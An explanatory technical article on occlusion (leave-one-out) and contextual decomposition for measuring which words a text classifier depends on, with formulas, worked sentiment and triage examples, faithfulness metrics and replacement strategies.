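# Occlusion and contextual decomposition: measuring which words a text classifier depends on

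## What it means for a text classifier to depend on a word

Occlusion and contextual decomposition measure how much individual words contribute to the output of a text classifier, a program that assigns texts to classes such as "positive" and "negative". Occlusion removes or replaces a word and records how the output changes. Contextual decomposition leaves the text intact and splits the numbers inside the classifier's neural network into a part due to a chosen word or phrase and a part due to everything else. Both methods produce local explanations, which account for one prediction on one input, whereas a global explanation would describe the classifier's behaviour as a whole. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke, 2021) adopts these terms from earlier surveys.

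A hospital that uses a text classifier to sort patients by urgency might want to know which words the classifier depends on. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) wrote artificial triage notes in which a very low blood pressure reading ought to determine the patient's urgency and a sentence about a worried family ought not to. Word scores should show which of the two influenced the classifier's decision.

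### From tokens to probabilities

A text classifier is a function. Its input is a sequence of tokens, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where a token is a word or piece of a word that the classifier reads as one unit. Its output is one raw score per class, the logit. A further step, the softmax, turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(class c) = exp(z_c) / (sum of exp(z_k) over all classes k)

The running example is a sentiment classifier reading "not worth the time". The phrase comes from a Yelp review in *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018), which introduced contextual decomposition. Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a logit of 2.0 and "positive" a logit of −1.0. The probability of "negative" is then e² / (e² + e⁻¹), or about 0.95.

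Each of the four words in this phrase can be one token. Current classifiers often split rarer strings into several tokens, as the models Delaunay tested do with a blood pressure reading such as 68/40. Anyone who scores words must therefore decide whether to score whole words or individual tokens.

The choice of output scale also affects the scores. Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so a large change in the evidence may barely change them. In an example of Delaunay's, removing one of two warning signs from a triage note lowers the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. With two classes, the log-odds equal the difference between the two logits (3.0 for "not worth the time" above), so they don't flatten in this way. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of scoring methods, take the logit of the class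 in question as the quantity to explain. Many occlusion studies use the probability instead.

### How an LSTM and a transformer read a sentence

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads from left to right, one token at a time. It looks up each token's word vector, which is a list of numbers, and combines it with a running memory of what came before. One gate controls how much of the old memory the network keeps, another how much new content enters, and a third how much of the memory passes into the network's current state. After the last word, "time", a final layer converts that state into logits. The word "not" can affect the logits only through what it added to the memory, which the gates at "worth", "the" and "time" have since rescaled.

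A transformer processes all the tokens in a text together. Each layer updates every token's internal vector, called its hidden state, by mixing in information from other tokens. This step, called attention, uses weights that the network computes separately for each text. In encoder models such as BERT, each token can draw on words to its left and right, while in decoder models, the type behind most chatbots, a token can draw only on what precedes it, as *Beyond Token Limits* (2025) explains. To turn an encoder into a classifier, developers commonly put a special marker in front of the text and feed the marker's final hidden state into a linear layer. *Dynamically Acquiring Text Content to Enable the Classification of Lesser-known Entities* (2026) describes this set-up for BERT and two related models.

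Occlusion needs only a classifier's inputs and outputs, so the same procedure works on an LSTM, a transformer or a commercial service whose internals are hidden. Murdoch, Liu and Yu designed contextual decomposition around the LSTM's gates, so later researchers had to write new rules for transformers. Those rules matter because most text classification now uses transformers. *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification* (2025) found that BERT-like encoders suit most classification tasks better than large language models because they perform well with less computation. Since September 2026, several companies have also released "decision models", language models that return class probabilities in a single pass without writing any text. Delaunay applied occlusion to five of them, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters.

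### Sensitivity, credit and mechanism

The statement "the classifier depends on the word *not*" can mean three things. It can be a claim about sensitivity, that the output would change if the word changed. It can be a claim about credit, that some share of the classifier's actual output is attributable to the word. Or it can be a claim about mechanism, that a particular computation inside the network uses the word, for example to reverse the effect of "worth".

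In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) distinguished sensitivity from credit for images. They argued that some heat maps show which changes would make a picture more or less like a car, rather than which parts of the picture are evidence for a car. The two kinds of map looked very different in their experiments.

Occlusion measures how sensitive the output is to removing a word, whereas contextual decomposition assigns the word credit for part of the output, so the two scores can have opposite signs without either being wrong. In an invented example, a classifier gives "not worth the time" a logit of 2.0 for "negative". If deleting "worth" lowers the logit to 0.6, occlusion gives the word a score of 2.0 − 0.6 = +1.4 towards "negative". Contextual decomposition might split the same 2.0 into −0.9 due to "worth" and 2.9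 due to everything else, including the effect of "not" on "worth". In that case "worth" counts against "negative", as a reader who thinks of it as a favourable word would expect.

Murdoch and colleagues found the same difference in a trained LSTM. In "used to be my favorite", earlier methods, including leave-one-out (occlusion applied to one word at a time), scored "favorite" as negative or neutral, whereas contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive. They counted this as a failure of the earlier methods. It is a failure if the aim is to measure what the favourable word contributed, but a negative score may be right for someone who wants to know what would happen without the word.

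Both methods deliver word scores. A word score is a number saying how much a word moved one prediction, and in which direction, and it always refers to one input and one class. For leave-one-out on the logit scale, the form that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, also use, the score of word i is

score(i) = z_c(x) − z_c(x without word i)

In contextual decomposition, a word's score is the relevant part β, which is the part of z_c that the method assigns to the word. The rest is the irrelevant part γ, so β + γ = z_c.

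Sarpong and Commey warn against treating the credit assigned to a word as a causal effect, because dividing a prediction among words is a different problem from predicting the result of an intervention. Occlusion does intervene, but only on the classifier's input. Its score measures the causal effect of a particular edit on a particular classifier, and gives no information about why reviewers dislike things.

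Occlusion cannot show how a network uses a word, because it does not examine the network's internal values. Contextual decomposition tracks the word through those values, but in its original form it reports only a final total for the phrase, not which gates or units produced it. Finding traces of a word inside the network also does not show that the network uses them. Madsen and colleagues note that a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property off the hidden states, can succeed perfectly on information that the network never uses for its prediction.

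### Origins

Researchers were explaining single predictions by withholding one input at a time before the method was used on text. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances*, proposed it for classifiers in general, comparing the prediction with and without knowledge of one feature's value. Zeiler and Fergus (2013, final version 2014), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, applied it to image recognition. They slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball in the picture was still visible.

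For text, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words, dimensions of word vectors and hidden units, and tested word erasure on LSTMs and a simpler recurrent network. Contextual decomposition followed in 2018. Its inventors objected that existing word scores ignored how words combine, even though modelling those combinations was the main reason for using an LSTM.

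### Faithfulness and plausibility

A set of word scores can look sensible but describe the classifier inaccurately. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Earlier work had often conflated the two.

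Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap between plausibility and faithfulness with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because they would trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones. But the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither user performance nor human judgement of an explanation's quality can measure faithfulness. Agreement with words that human annotators marked as evidence also measures plausibility, because the annotators know what ought to matter, but the classifier may have used something else.

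They also doubt that any method will ever be strictly faithful. An explanation simplifies, so it must deviate from what the model does on some inputs, and anyone who looks for those inputs will find them. They suggest judging faithfulness by degree instead, and the degree may differ between models, tasks and even single inputs. A heat map over words marks some words as more important than others, so they describe an obvious test, which is to erase the words marked as important and see whether the prediction changes.

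### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the deletion curve

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, turned this erasure test into two standard formulas. Let p(x) be the probability of the class that the classifier predicted on the full text x, and let r be the words with the highest scores. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

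sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the top words lowered the predicted class's probability a lot. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means that the top words alone give nearly the original probability. Comprehensiveness is negative if the classifier becomes more confident without the words that supposedly drove its decision.

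Both formulas need a cut-off for how many words count as "top". DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. Delaunay uses the same cut-offs and also computes comprehensiveness on the log-odds scale. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent.

The deletion curve removes the need to choose. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined it for images: remove the pixels in order of importance, most important first, and plot the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. If the ranking is good the curve falls early, and the area under it is small. For a text of n words, with p_k the probability after removing the top k, the area under straight lines between the points is

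area = (1/n) × (sum over k = 1, …, n of (p_(k−1) + p_k) / 2)

A three-word text, "not worth it", is enough to work all of this through. The probabilities are invented.

| Words left in the text | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| not worth it | 0.95 |
| not worth | 0.90 |
| not it | 0.80 |
| worth it | 0.20 |
| not | 0.70 |
| it | 0.45 |
| (none) | 0.50 |

Leave-one-out gives "not" a score of 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, "worth" 0.15 and "it" 0.05. With "not" as the only top word, comprehensiveness is 0.75 and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. With "not" and "worth" as the top words, the values are 0.50 and 0.05. The averages are 0.625 for comprehensiveness and 0.15 for sufficiency. The deletion curve runs through 0.95, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.50, and the area under it is about 0.46. The curve rises after its first drop because "worth" without "not" is praise, so deleting it makes the text more negative.

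Reversing the ranking, so that "it" comes first and "not" last, lowers average comprehensiveness to 0.15 and raises average sufficiency to 0.625. (In a text this short, reversing the order swaps the two averages.) The curve runs through 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50, and the area under it is about 0.78. The leave-one-out ranking scores better on all three measures, as it should.

The relative effect of removing different words also depends on the scale. Removing "not" lowers the probability 15 times as much as removing "it". On log-odds, the drops are 4.33 and 0.75, so removing "not" has just under 6 times the effect.

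Raw values depend on the classifier as much as on the scores, so DeYoung and colleagues also report what random scores achieve for comparison. In their results for movie reviews, from a classifier that combined BERT with an LSTM, the more plausible scores did worse on a measure of faithfulness. They compared attention weights with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text. Attention agreed better with the words people had marked, at 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME on a measure of how well the scores rank the marked words above the rest. But LIME did better on comprehensiveness, at 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. Critics object to this removal test because it relies on the classifier's response to texts with words missing.

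## Scoring a word by removing it

Leave-one-out is a short procedure. For a text of n words:

1. Run the classifier on the full text and record its output for one chosen class.
2. Delete the first word, run the classifier on the rest, and record the output for the same class.
3. Subtract the second number from the first. The difference is the word's score.
4. Put the word back, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other word.

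This takes n + 1 runs, one for the full text and one for each word. A word that occurs twice gets two scores, because the procedure deletes one position at a time. With invented numbers, the five runs for "not worth the time" might look like this:

| Deleted word | Log-odds of "negative" | Probability of "negative" | Score (log-odds) | Score (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 3.0 | 0.953 | | |
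| not | −2.0 | 0.119 | 5.0 | 0.83 |
| worth | 1.2 | 0.769 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| the | 2.9 | 0.948 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| time | 3.2 | 0.961 | −0.2 | −0.008 |

Short texts take little time to score. On three of the decision models that Delaunay timed, a run took between 24 and 64 milliseconds, so scoring a 40-word triage note would take one to three seconds. The 27-billion-parameter model took nearly two seconds per run, so the same note would take about 80 seconds.

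Long inputs to large models are harder. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, applied leave-one-out to language models with 70 and 72 billion parameters that answer questions from supplied documents. They removed whole sentences or paragraphs and measured the fall in the log-probability of the model's original answer. Three shortcuts made this affordable:

- **Caching.** In a decoder model, everything before the deleted sentence keeps the same internal values, and reusing them saves about half the computation without changing the scores. (An encoder such as BERT gains nothing from this.)
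- **Working from large pieces to small ones.** They remove whole paragraphs first, keep only the paragraphs with the highest scores, and then score the sentences in those.
- **A smaller stand-in.** A model with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the same family scores the large model's answer. In one test, keeping the half of the sources that the small model scored highest retained 90 per cent of the important ones.

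Combinations of these shortcuts ran more than 300 times faster than plain leave-one-out. The last two are approximations, and scores from a stand-in model apply to the large model only to the extent that the two respond similarly.

### The choice of class and the meaning of a negative score

*Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) scores words for the class the classifier predicted. A positive score means that deleting the word lowered the classifier's confidence in that class, and a negative score means that deleting it raised the confidence. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) defines scores for any target class, so a user can also find out which words supported the class ranked second.

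The choice of class hardly matters when there are only two, because a word's score for "positive" is its score for "negative" with the sign reversed. With three or more, a word's probability scores still add up to zero across the classes, but its score for one class no longer determines its scores for the others. For example, deleting a blood pressure reading from a triage note might shift probability from "immediate" to "urgent" and leave "non-urgent" unchanged.

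A third option is to score words against the correct class, as judged by human annotators. This gives the same scores as using the predicted class when the classifier is right. When the classifier is wrong, a negative score for the correct class means the word contributed to the mistake.

Leave-one-out can give a word a negative score that seems odd. Wallace and colleagues trained an LSTM on film reviews and found that "terribly" scored negative in a sentence calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic". To test whether this was an isolated case, they took positive reviews containing "great", replaced it with "awesome", "wonderful" or "impressive", and put "terribly" in front. They then ranked the words in each of the 66 resulting examples, with 1 as the most negative. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.68.

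They regard this as a failure and attribute it to measuring confidence, because neural networks can be very confident even about meaningless snippets of text. They replace confidence with the share of the most similar training examples that belong to the predicted class. On that measure, "terribly" had an average rank of 7.9, and the heat maps highlighted 3.65 words per sentence instead of 5.79.

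But a score that looks wrong to a reader can still be accurate, as with "favorite" in "used to be my favorite". If deleting "terribly" makes this LSTM more confident that a review is positive, the negative score shows a weakness in the classifier.

### Removing phrases and sliding windows

The same subtraction works for a phrase, by deleting all its words at once and recording the change. The phrase's score need not equal the sum of its words' scores. In the earlier example, "not worth it", deleting "not" lowered the probability of "negative" by 0.75 and deleting "worth" lowered it by 0.15, but deleting both lowered it by only 0.50. For larger units, the sum can track the score closely. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores, which is why their paragraph-first shortcut works.

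Poerner and colleagues score single words with a sliding window. They delete each sequence of N consecutive words that contains the word, one sequence at a time, and average the changes in the logit. With N = 2, the score of "worth" in "not worth the time" is the average effect of deleting "not worth" and deleting "worth the". The number of classifier evaluations stays about the same, because neighbouring words share windows. The scores are less precise, however, because "the" now receives part of the effect of "worth".

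### Probability or log-odds

Wallace and colleagues treat a drop in probability, a drop in the class score and a rise in the loss as equivalent, where the loss is −ln p and p is the probability of the class. Probability, log-probability and log-odds do give the same leave-one-out ranking of the words in one text, because they rise and fall together. The table above has the same order on both scales, and only the relative sizes differ.

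The size of a score matters when someone compares scores between texts or averages them. Log-odds of v correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−v)). In Delaunay's triage note with two warning signs, the removed sign has a score of 4.5 − 2.8 = 1.7 on log-odds but only 0.989 − 0.943 = 0.046 on probability, even though the odds fall from about 90 to 1 to about 16 to 1. If the classifier had started at log-odds of 0.85, the same drop of 1.7 would have lowered the probability from 0.70 to 0.30, giving a score of 0.40, almost nine times as large. Probability changes less near 0 and 1 for the same change in log-odds, an effect called saturation.

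Log-probability, the scale that Liu and colleagues use, saturates near 1 as well. In the triage example it falls by just 0.048.

Log-odds have the opposite weakness, because they magnify tiny changes in probability near 0 and 1. When a probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.999, the log-odds drop by 2.3, more than the 1.7 for the warning sign, though the change would make no difference to a nurse. Delaunay reduces the problem by limiting probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999, which keeps the log-odds between −9.21 and 9.21. With more than two classes, he computes the odds of the chosen class against all the others combined.

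The raw logit of a single class can also mislead. If deleting a word lowers the logits of both "negative" and "positive" by 1, the word gets a score of 1 for "negative" even though the probabilities haven't changed. Its log-odds score is correctly zero. Probability is the natural scale for someone who acts on the classifier's predicted risk, while log-odds are better for comparing how much evidence different words supplied.

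### Word erasure in three recurrent networks

Li and colleagues used a relative scale, which makes their figures hard to interpret. They trained three networks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 11,855 sentences from film reviews, each labelled with one of five grades from very negative to very positive. The recurrent network without gates graded 45.3 per cent of sentences correctly, the LSTM 50.1 per cent, and the bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions, 52.6 per cent, the best result then known for this test.

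For each word, they measured the loss on the correct label with and without the word, divided the change by the original loss, and averaged over all the test sentences containing the word. Some of the results:

| Word | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | Plain recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| masterpiece | 104 | 32 | 3.3 |
| dreadful | 44 | 32 | 6.2 |
| pathetic | 17 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| greatest | 9.5 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
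| hated | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| disaster | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.02 |

The formula printed in the paper cannot have produced the published scores. Let S be the loss on the full sentence and S′ the loss without the word. The printed score is the average of (S − S′)/S, which equals 1 − S′/S. Losses are never negative, so this score cannot exceed 1, and a helpful word would get a negative score. Using log-likelihoods instead of losses doesn't help, because the ratio S′/S stays the same. The published scores range from just above −1 to 104, which fits the reversed formula, (S′ − S)/S, so the sign in the printed formula is almost certainly a mistake.

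On that reading, a score of 104 means that the average loss grew to 105 times its original size. The score may be this high because the original loss was tiny. For example, if the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01. If deleting a word lowers that probability to 0.35, the loss rises to 1.05 and the word's score is about 103. If the probability instead falls from 0.60 to 0.35, the score is about 1.

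Li and colleagues concluded from the higher scores that the bidirectional LSTM is more sensitive to sentiment words, and suggested that gates help a network focus on them. The scores alone can't establish this, because a network that is more confident when it is right has smaller losses to divide by, and so gets higher scores even if deleting a word affects its predictions no more. A few very confident sentences can also dominate the average for a rare word. Absolute changes in log-odds would have distinguished between these explanations.

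Their negative scores are easier to interpret, because they can't go below −1, the value at which deleting the word removes the whole loss. For the bidirectional LSTM, the lowest was −0.90, for "revelatory" in a negative review that called a film flat but praised one performance. Li and colleagues sorted such cases into four kinds of error:

- The word describes the film's content, not its quality, as when a film "evokes shame" (−0.84).
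- The context reverses the word's usual sense, as in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" (−0.82).
- The word is hypothetical or ironic, as in "i should be enjoying this" (−0.81).
- The word belongs to a concession, as "revelatory" does, or "pleasing" in "intermittently pleasing but mostly routine" (−0.72).

Some entries in their lists fit none of these. "Captivating" scored −0.76 in a review that calls a film "a captivating cross-cultural comedy of manners", which is plain praise. The correct label was "positive", not "very positive", so the word may have pushed the network one grade too high. This kind of error analysis also needs the correct labels, which nobody has for new texts.

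The researchers also applied this score to the individual numbers in each word's vector. With GloVe, a popular set of vectors, one of the 50 numbers in each vector dominated almost every task. When the researchers removed it and retrained the network, another number became dominant. They then removed both and retrained, and accuracy at tagging parts of speech was 0.914, compared with 0.912 originally. A high erasure score shows that a particular trained network relies on an input, but another network may do just as well without it.

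Leave-one-out still works on current models when one word determines the decision. Delaunay instructed four decision models to classify a routine medical note as "immediate" if it contained an arbitrary code word such as "velvet". In the 22 evaluations where a model followed the instruction, deleting the code word lowered the probability of "immediate" from about 0.98 to below 0.01, and leave-one-out ranked the code word first every time. It did less well when either of two code words was enough, since deleting one left the other in place.

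### The fewest words that flip the decision

A ranking does not show how many of the top words must be removed to change the classifier's decision. Li and colleagues therefore also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label. Trying every combination is infeasible for all but short texts, because a 100-word text contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million sets of five.

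Instead, they kept the classifier fixed and trained a second network by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. This network goes through the text, keeping or deleting each word. It receives a reward of 1/k if deleting k words changes the classifier's label and nothing otherwise, so fewer deletions bring a larger reward. A penalty for switching between keeping and deleting within a sentence makes the network more likely to remove whole phrases.

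Li and colleagues tested this on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which averaged 120 words and had separate ratings from 1 to 5 for service, rooms, value and location. In the published samples, the deleted words were mostly phrases about the aspect being rated. A bidirectional LSTM needed more deletions than a memory network (a model that uses attention over words and sentences), and some of the deleted passages were about other aspects of the hotel. The researchers took this as evidence that the memory network was the better classifier.

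The evidence for that is thin. They give examples but no average set size and no count of how often the search succeeded. The search is approximate, so a long set may mean that the second network missed a shorter one. The LSTM was also a poor classifier. Its accuracy was 29.8 per cent on rooms and 30.5 per cent on value, while a simple word-counting model reached 42.0 and 39.0 per cent.

Martens and Provost had studied the same problem more systematically in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014), which followed their 2011 working paper, *Explaining Documents' Classifications*. Their case was a company that keeps advertisements off web pages with adult content and has to justify its decisions to customers. They argued that thousands of word scores would not help, because nobody could tell from them which combination of words had led to the decision. They defined an explanation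 as a set of words that changes the class when all of them are removed, but not when only some are. A text can have several such sets, of different sizes.

Their algorithm begins with leave-one-out. If no single deletion changes the class, it takes the word whose deletion lowered the score most and tries deleting it together with each of the other words. It continues from whichever combination has lowered the score most, and skips any combination that contains a set it has already found to change the class.

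For a linear classifier, which adds up one fixed contribution per word, the first set this method finds is always as small as possible. Suppose a page counts as "adult" when its total is above 0. The words contribute 0.9 for "adult", 0.7 for "enter", 0.4 for "welcome" and −0.3 for "policy", and the constant is −0.5, so the total is 1.2. Deleting "adult" leaves 0.3, and deleting "enter" as well leaves −0.4, which flips the decision. Deleting a single word can't flip it, because the largest contribution, 0.9, is less than the total. Deleting "adult" and "welcome" also flips the decision, leaving −0.1, but deleting "enter" and "welcome" doesn't, because it leaves 0.1.

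In a linear model, removing words from the highest-ranked down until the predicted class changes gives the smallest set of words whose removal changes it. This is not guaranteed for LSTMs and transformers, where a word's effect depends on which other words are present. If two words provide the same evidence, each may rank low because the other remains when it is removed, but removing both may change the class.

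Martens and Provost tested the algorithm on a collection of 25,706 web pages, with these results when they allowed at most 30 words per set:

| Classifier | Pages with a set found | Average size of the smallest set | Average time to the first set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 84% | 15.1 words | 3 seconds |
| Non-linear | 82% | 11.1 words | 169 seconds |

The non-linear classifier took longer because each run was slower. Most of the pages without a short set had so much evidence that they stayed above the threshold even after 30 deletions.

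For the linear classifier, the sets of removed words were smaller for pages it wrongly labelled as adult (9.2 words on average) than for pages it correctly labelled as adult (15.3 words). For one of the wrongly labelled pages, the set contained only two words, "searches" and "airline". For other supposed errors, the sets were full of explicit terms, which suggested that the human label was wrong.

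Deletion works unusually well for bag-of-words classifiers. They ignore word order and use only the count of each word, so deleting a word sets its count to zero, the value it already has in most documents. Deleting "worth" from "not worth the time" leaves an LSTM or a transformer with "not the time", so its output depends partly on how it responds to a phrase with a different meaning.

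## What to put in the place of a removed word

Leave-one-out compares a classifier's output with and without a word, so the person computing the scores must choose what input to use for the text without the word. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) sorted 26 explanation methods by how they remove part of the input, which behaviour of the model they explain, and how they turn the results into a score for each part. A bag-of-words classifier can set a removed word's count to zero, but LSTMs and transformers have no equivalent, so researchers have tried deleting the word or replacing it with a vector of zeros, a token for unknown words, a mask token or other words.

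### What the classifier receives

Deleting a word can change a phrase's meaning, as when "not worth the time" becomes "not the time", or make it ungrammatical. It also shortens the text, so an LSTM takes one fewer step. A transformer such as BERT adds a position vector to each token's vector, so deleting "worth" changes the input vectors for "the" and "time", which move forward by one place. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, introduced a variant that avoids this shift by setting the transformer's attention mask so that no other token can attend to the hidden one. All the other tokens keep their positions.

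Replacing a word with a vector of zeros removes the word but keeps its position. An LSTM still takes a step there, and its gates still alter the memory because they depend on the previous state as well as the current word. Zeros aren't automatically neutral in a transformer either. *What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, 2026) hid parts of DNA sequences from a classifier by shrinking the tokens' vectors towards zero. Even with everything hidden, the classifier didn't give every class about the same probability, as it should have. The classifier averaged the final hidden states of all positions, including the hidden ones, so the researchers had to blank those states too.

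The unknown-word token stands for strings the vocabulary doesn't cover. Current tokenizers split most rare words into known pieces, so this token seldom occurs in training, and a classifier has little chance to learn a sensible response to it.

The mask token marks a blank. BERT's pretraining, the general stage before anyone adapts it to a task, consists largely of filling in such blanks, but the labelled examples used for fine-tuning, the next stage, normally contain none. Many decoder models have no mask token, though Delaunay compared masking with deletion on current decision models.

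Another word in the gap gives the classifier an ordinary phrase, such as "not all the time". The substitute brings its own meaning with it, however, so researchers average over many substitutes, weighted by how well they fit. (A later method for phrases does the reverse, keeping the phrase and sampling the words around it.)

The five scores therefore measure, respectively, the effects of shortening the text by a word, leaving the position empty, filling it with a word outside the vocabulary, filling it with a blank, and replacing the word with another that fits.

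Hase and colleagues compared deleting words, hiding them with the attention mask, and replacing them with zero vectors, the mask token or sampled words. They trained two similar encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, ten times each on each of two tasks. The first, SST-2, is the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. In the second, SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random and measured how much accuracy fell.

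The attention mask and the mask token reduced performance the least. On SST-2, RoBERTa lost up to 4.7 percentage points more with deletion than with the attention mask, and BERT lost up to 10.5 points more with zero vectors than with the mask token. Averaging over sampled words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a stand-in for how familiar the altered texts are to the classifier. This is doubtful when a language model supplies the replacement words. If the model fills in half of a film review, the new review may be fluent but express the opposite opinion, and a good classifier should then change its answer.

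### Averaging over likely substitutes

The averaging method treats the removed word as unknown, not as absent. For each word w that could stand at position i, take the probability of w given the rest of the text, multiply it by the classifier's probability for class c with w in place, and add up the products:

p(c | rest) = sum over w of p(w | rest) × p(c | rest with w at i)

A language model supplies the first factor. BERT can do this directly, because it gives a probability for every word in its vocabulary when it receives a text with a mask token at position i. The classifier supplies the second factor, in one run per substitute. The score is the drop from the full text to this average:

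score(i) = p(c | x) − sum over w of p(w | rest) × p(c | rest with w at i)

Suppose someone scores "not" in "not worth the time", which the classifier calls negative with a probability of 0.953. The language model receives "___ worth the time" and proposes three words (all numbers are invented):

| Substitute | Probability under the language model | Classifier's probability of "negative" | Product |
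|---|---|---|---|
| well | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| not | 0.30 | 0.953 | 0.286 |
| hardly | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.186 |

The products add up to 0.492, so "not" scores 0.953 − 0.492 = 0.46, compared with 0.83 under deletion. Averaging gives a lower score because half of the probability is on substitutes that keep the phrase negative.

Harbecke and Alt (2020) proposed this method in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* after considering an imaginary classifier that labels every ungrammatical text negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" as positive. Deleting almost any word from a positive review makes the text ungrammatical and the output negative, so almost every word seems important. Deleting words from a negative review leaves the output negative, so no word seems important. The scores would reflect the classifier's response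 to bad grammar rather than to sentiment.

They tested the method on RoBERTa classifiers for three tasks, with BERT proposing the substitutes. For each sentence they computed the correlation between the averaging scores and the scores from simpler replacements, and then took the mean over all sentences:

| Task | Correlation with deletion | Correlation with the unknown-word token |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
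| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The low figure for CoLA makes sense because that classifier has to detect ungrammatical sentences. Deleting a word from a grammatical sentence often makes it ungrammatical, whereas a good substitute usually leaves the grammar intact. The correlations show that the choice of replacement matters, but not which choice is better. Harbecke and Alt say no general test for explanations exists.

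In one of their examples, the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", only their methods gave "forced" a high score. They drew 100 substitutes for the word. With "cold" in its place, the classifier's probability that the review was negative was still almost 1. With "warm" it was 0.0007 and with "beautiful" 0.00014, even though "thoroughly condescending" was still there. The averaged score for "forced" therefore reflects both how the classifier responds to that word and how strongly it responds to praise in the same position. They also proposed a companion measure, the standard deviation of the output across substitutes, which describes the position regardless of the original word.

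Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, used the same average but converted it to log-odds before subtracting. They compared this method with substituting the unknown-word token and with substituting "zero", which in their set-up is token number zero in BERT's vocabulary. That token is used to pad short texts, and its learned vector need not consist of zeros. In "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the second comma with the padding token lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.979 to 0.890, a large effect for a comma. Replacing it with "not" lowered the probability to 0.457, but BERT gave "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so "not" adds 0.001 to the comma's averaged score on the probability scale.

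Kim and colleagues explained the predictions of an LSTM, a convolutional network and BERT on SST-2, and of another LSTM on SNLI. Across 500 explanations, words that human annotators had marked as neutral had a mean score of 0.053 with averaging and 0.175 with zero. Kim and colleagues also drew deletion curves for 700 SST-2 sentences, replacing the highest-scored words with words sampled from BERT until 20 per cent of the words had been replaced. The mean area under the curve, where lower is better, was 0.497 for averaging, 0.517 for the unknown-word token and 0.528 for zero.

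The method takes a lot of computation, since BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries and each substitute needs its own run. Leaving out substitutes with a probability below 0.00001 cut the number to 791 per word and barely changed the scores (the correlation was 0.9999). A cut-off of 0.001 left 33 substitutes and gave a correlation of 0.993.

The scores also depend on the language model. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews before using it to generate substitutes, the score of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. They regard the new scores as more accurate because neither word should affect a review's sentiment, which is a judgement of plausibility. The classifier was the same both times, so at least one of the two scores for "film" misstates how much the classifier relied on that word.

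### When the language model restores the word

A language model that predicts missing words well will often predict the one that somebody has just removed. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, argue that this makes averaging unreliable for single words. Let q be the probability that the language model gives to the original word, and m the weighted average of the classifier's output over all the other substitutes. The score then simplifies to

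score(i) = (1 − q) × (p(c | x) − m)

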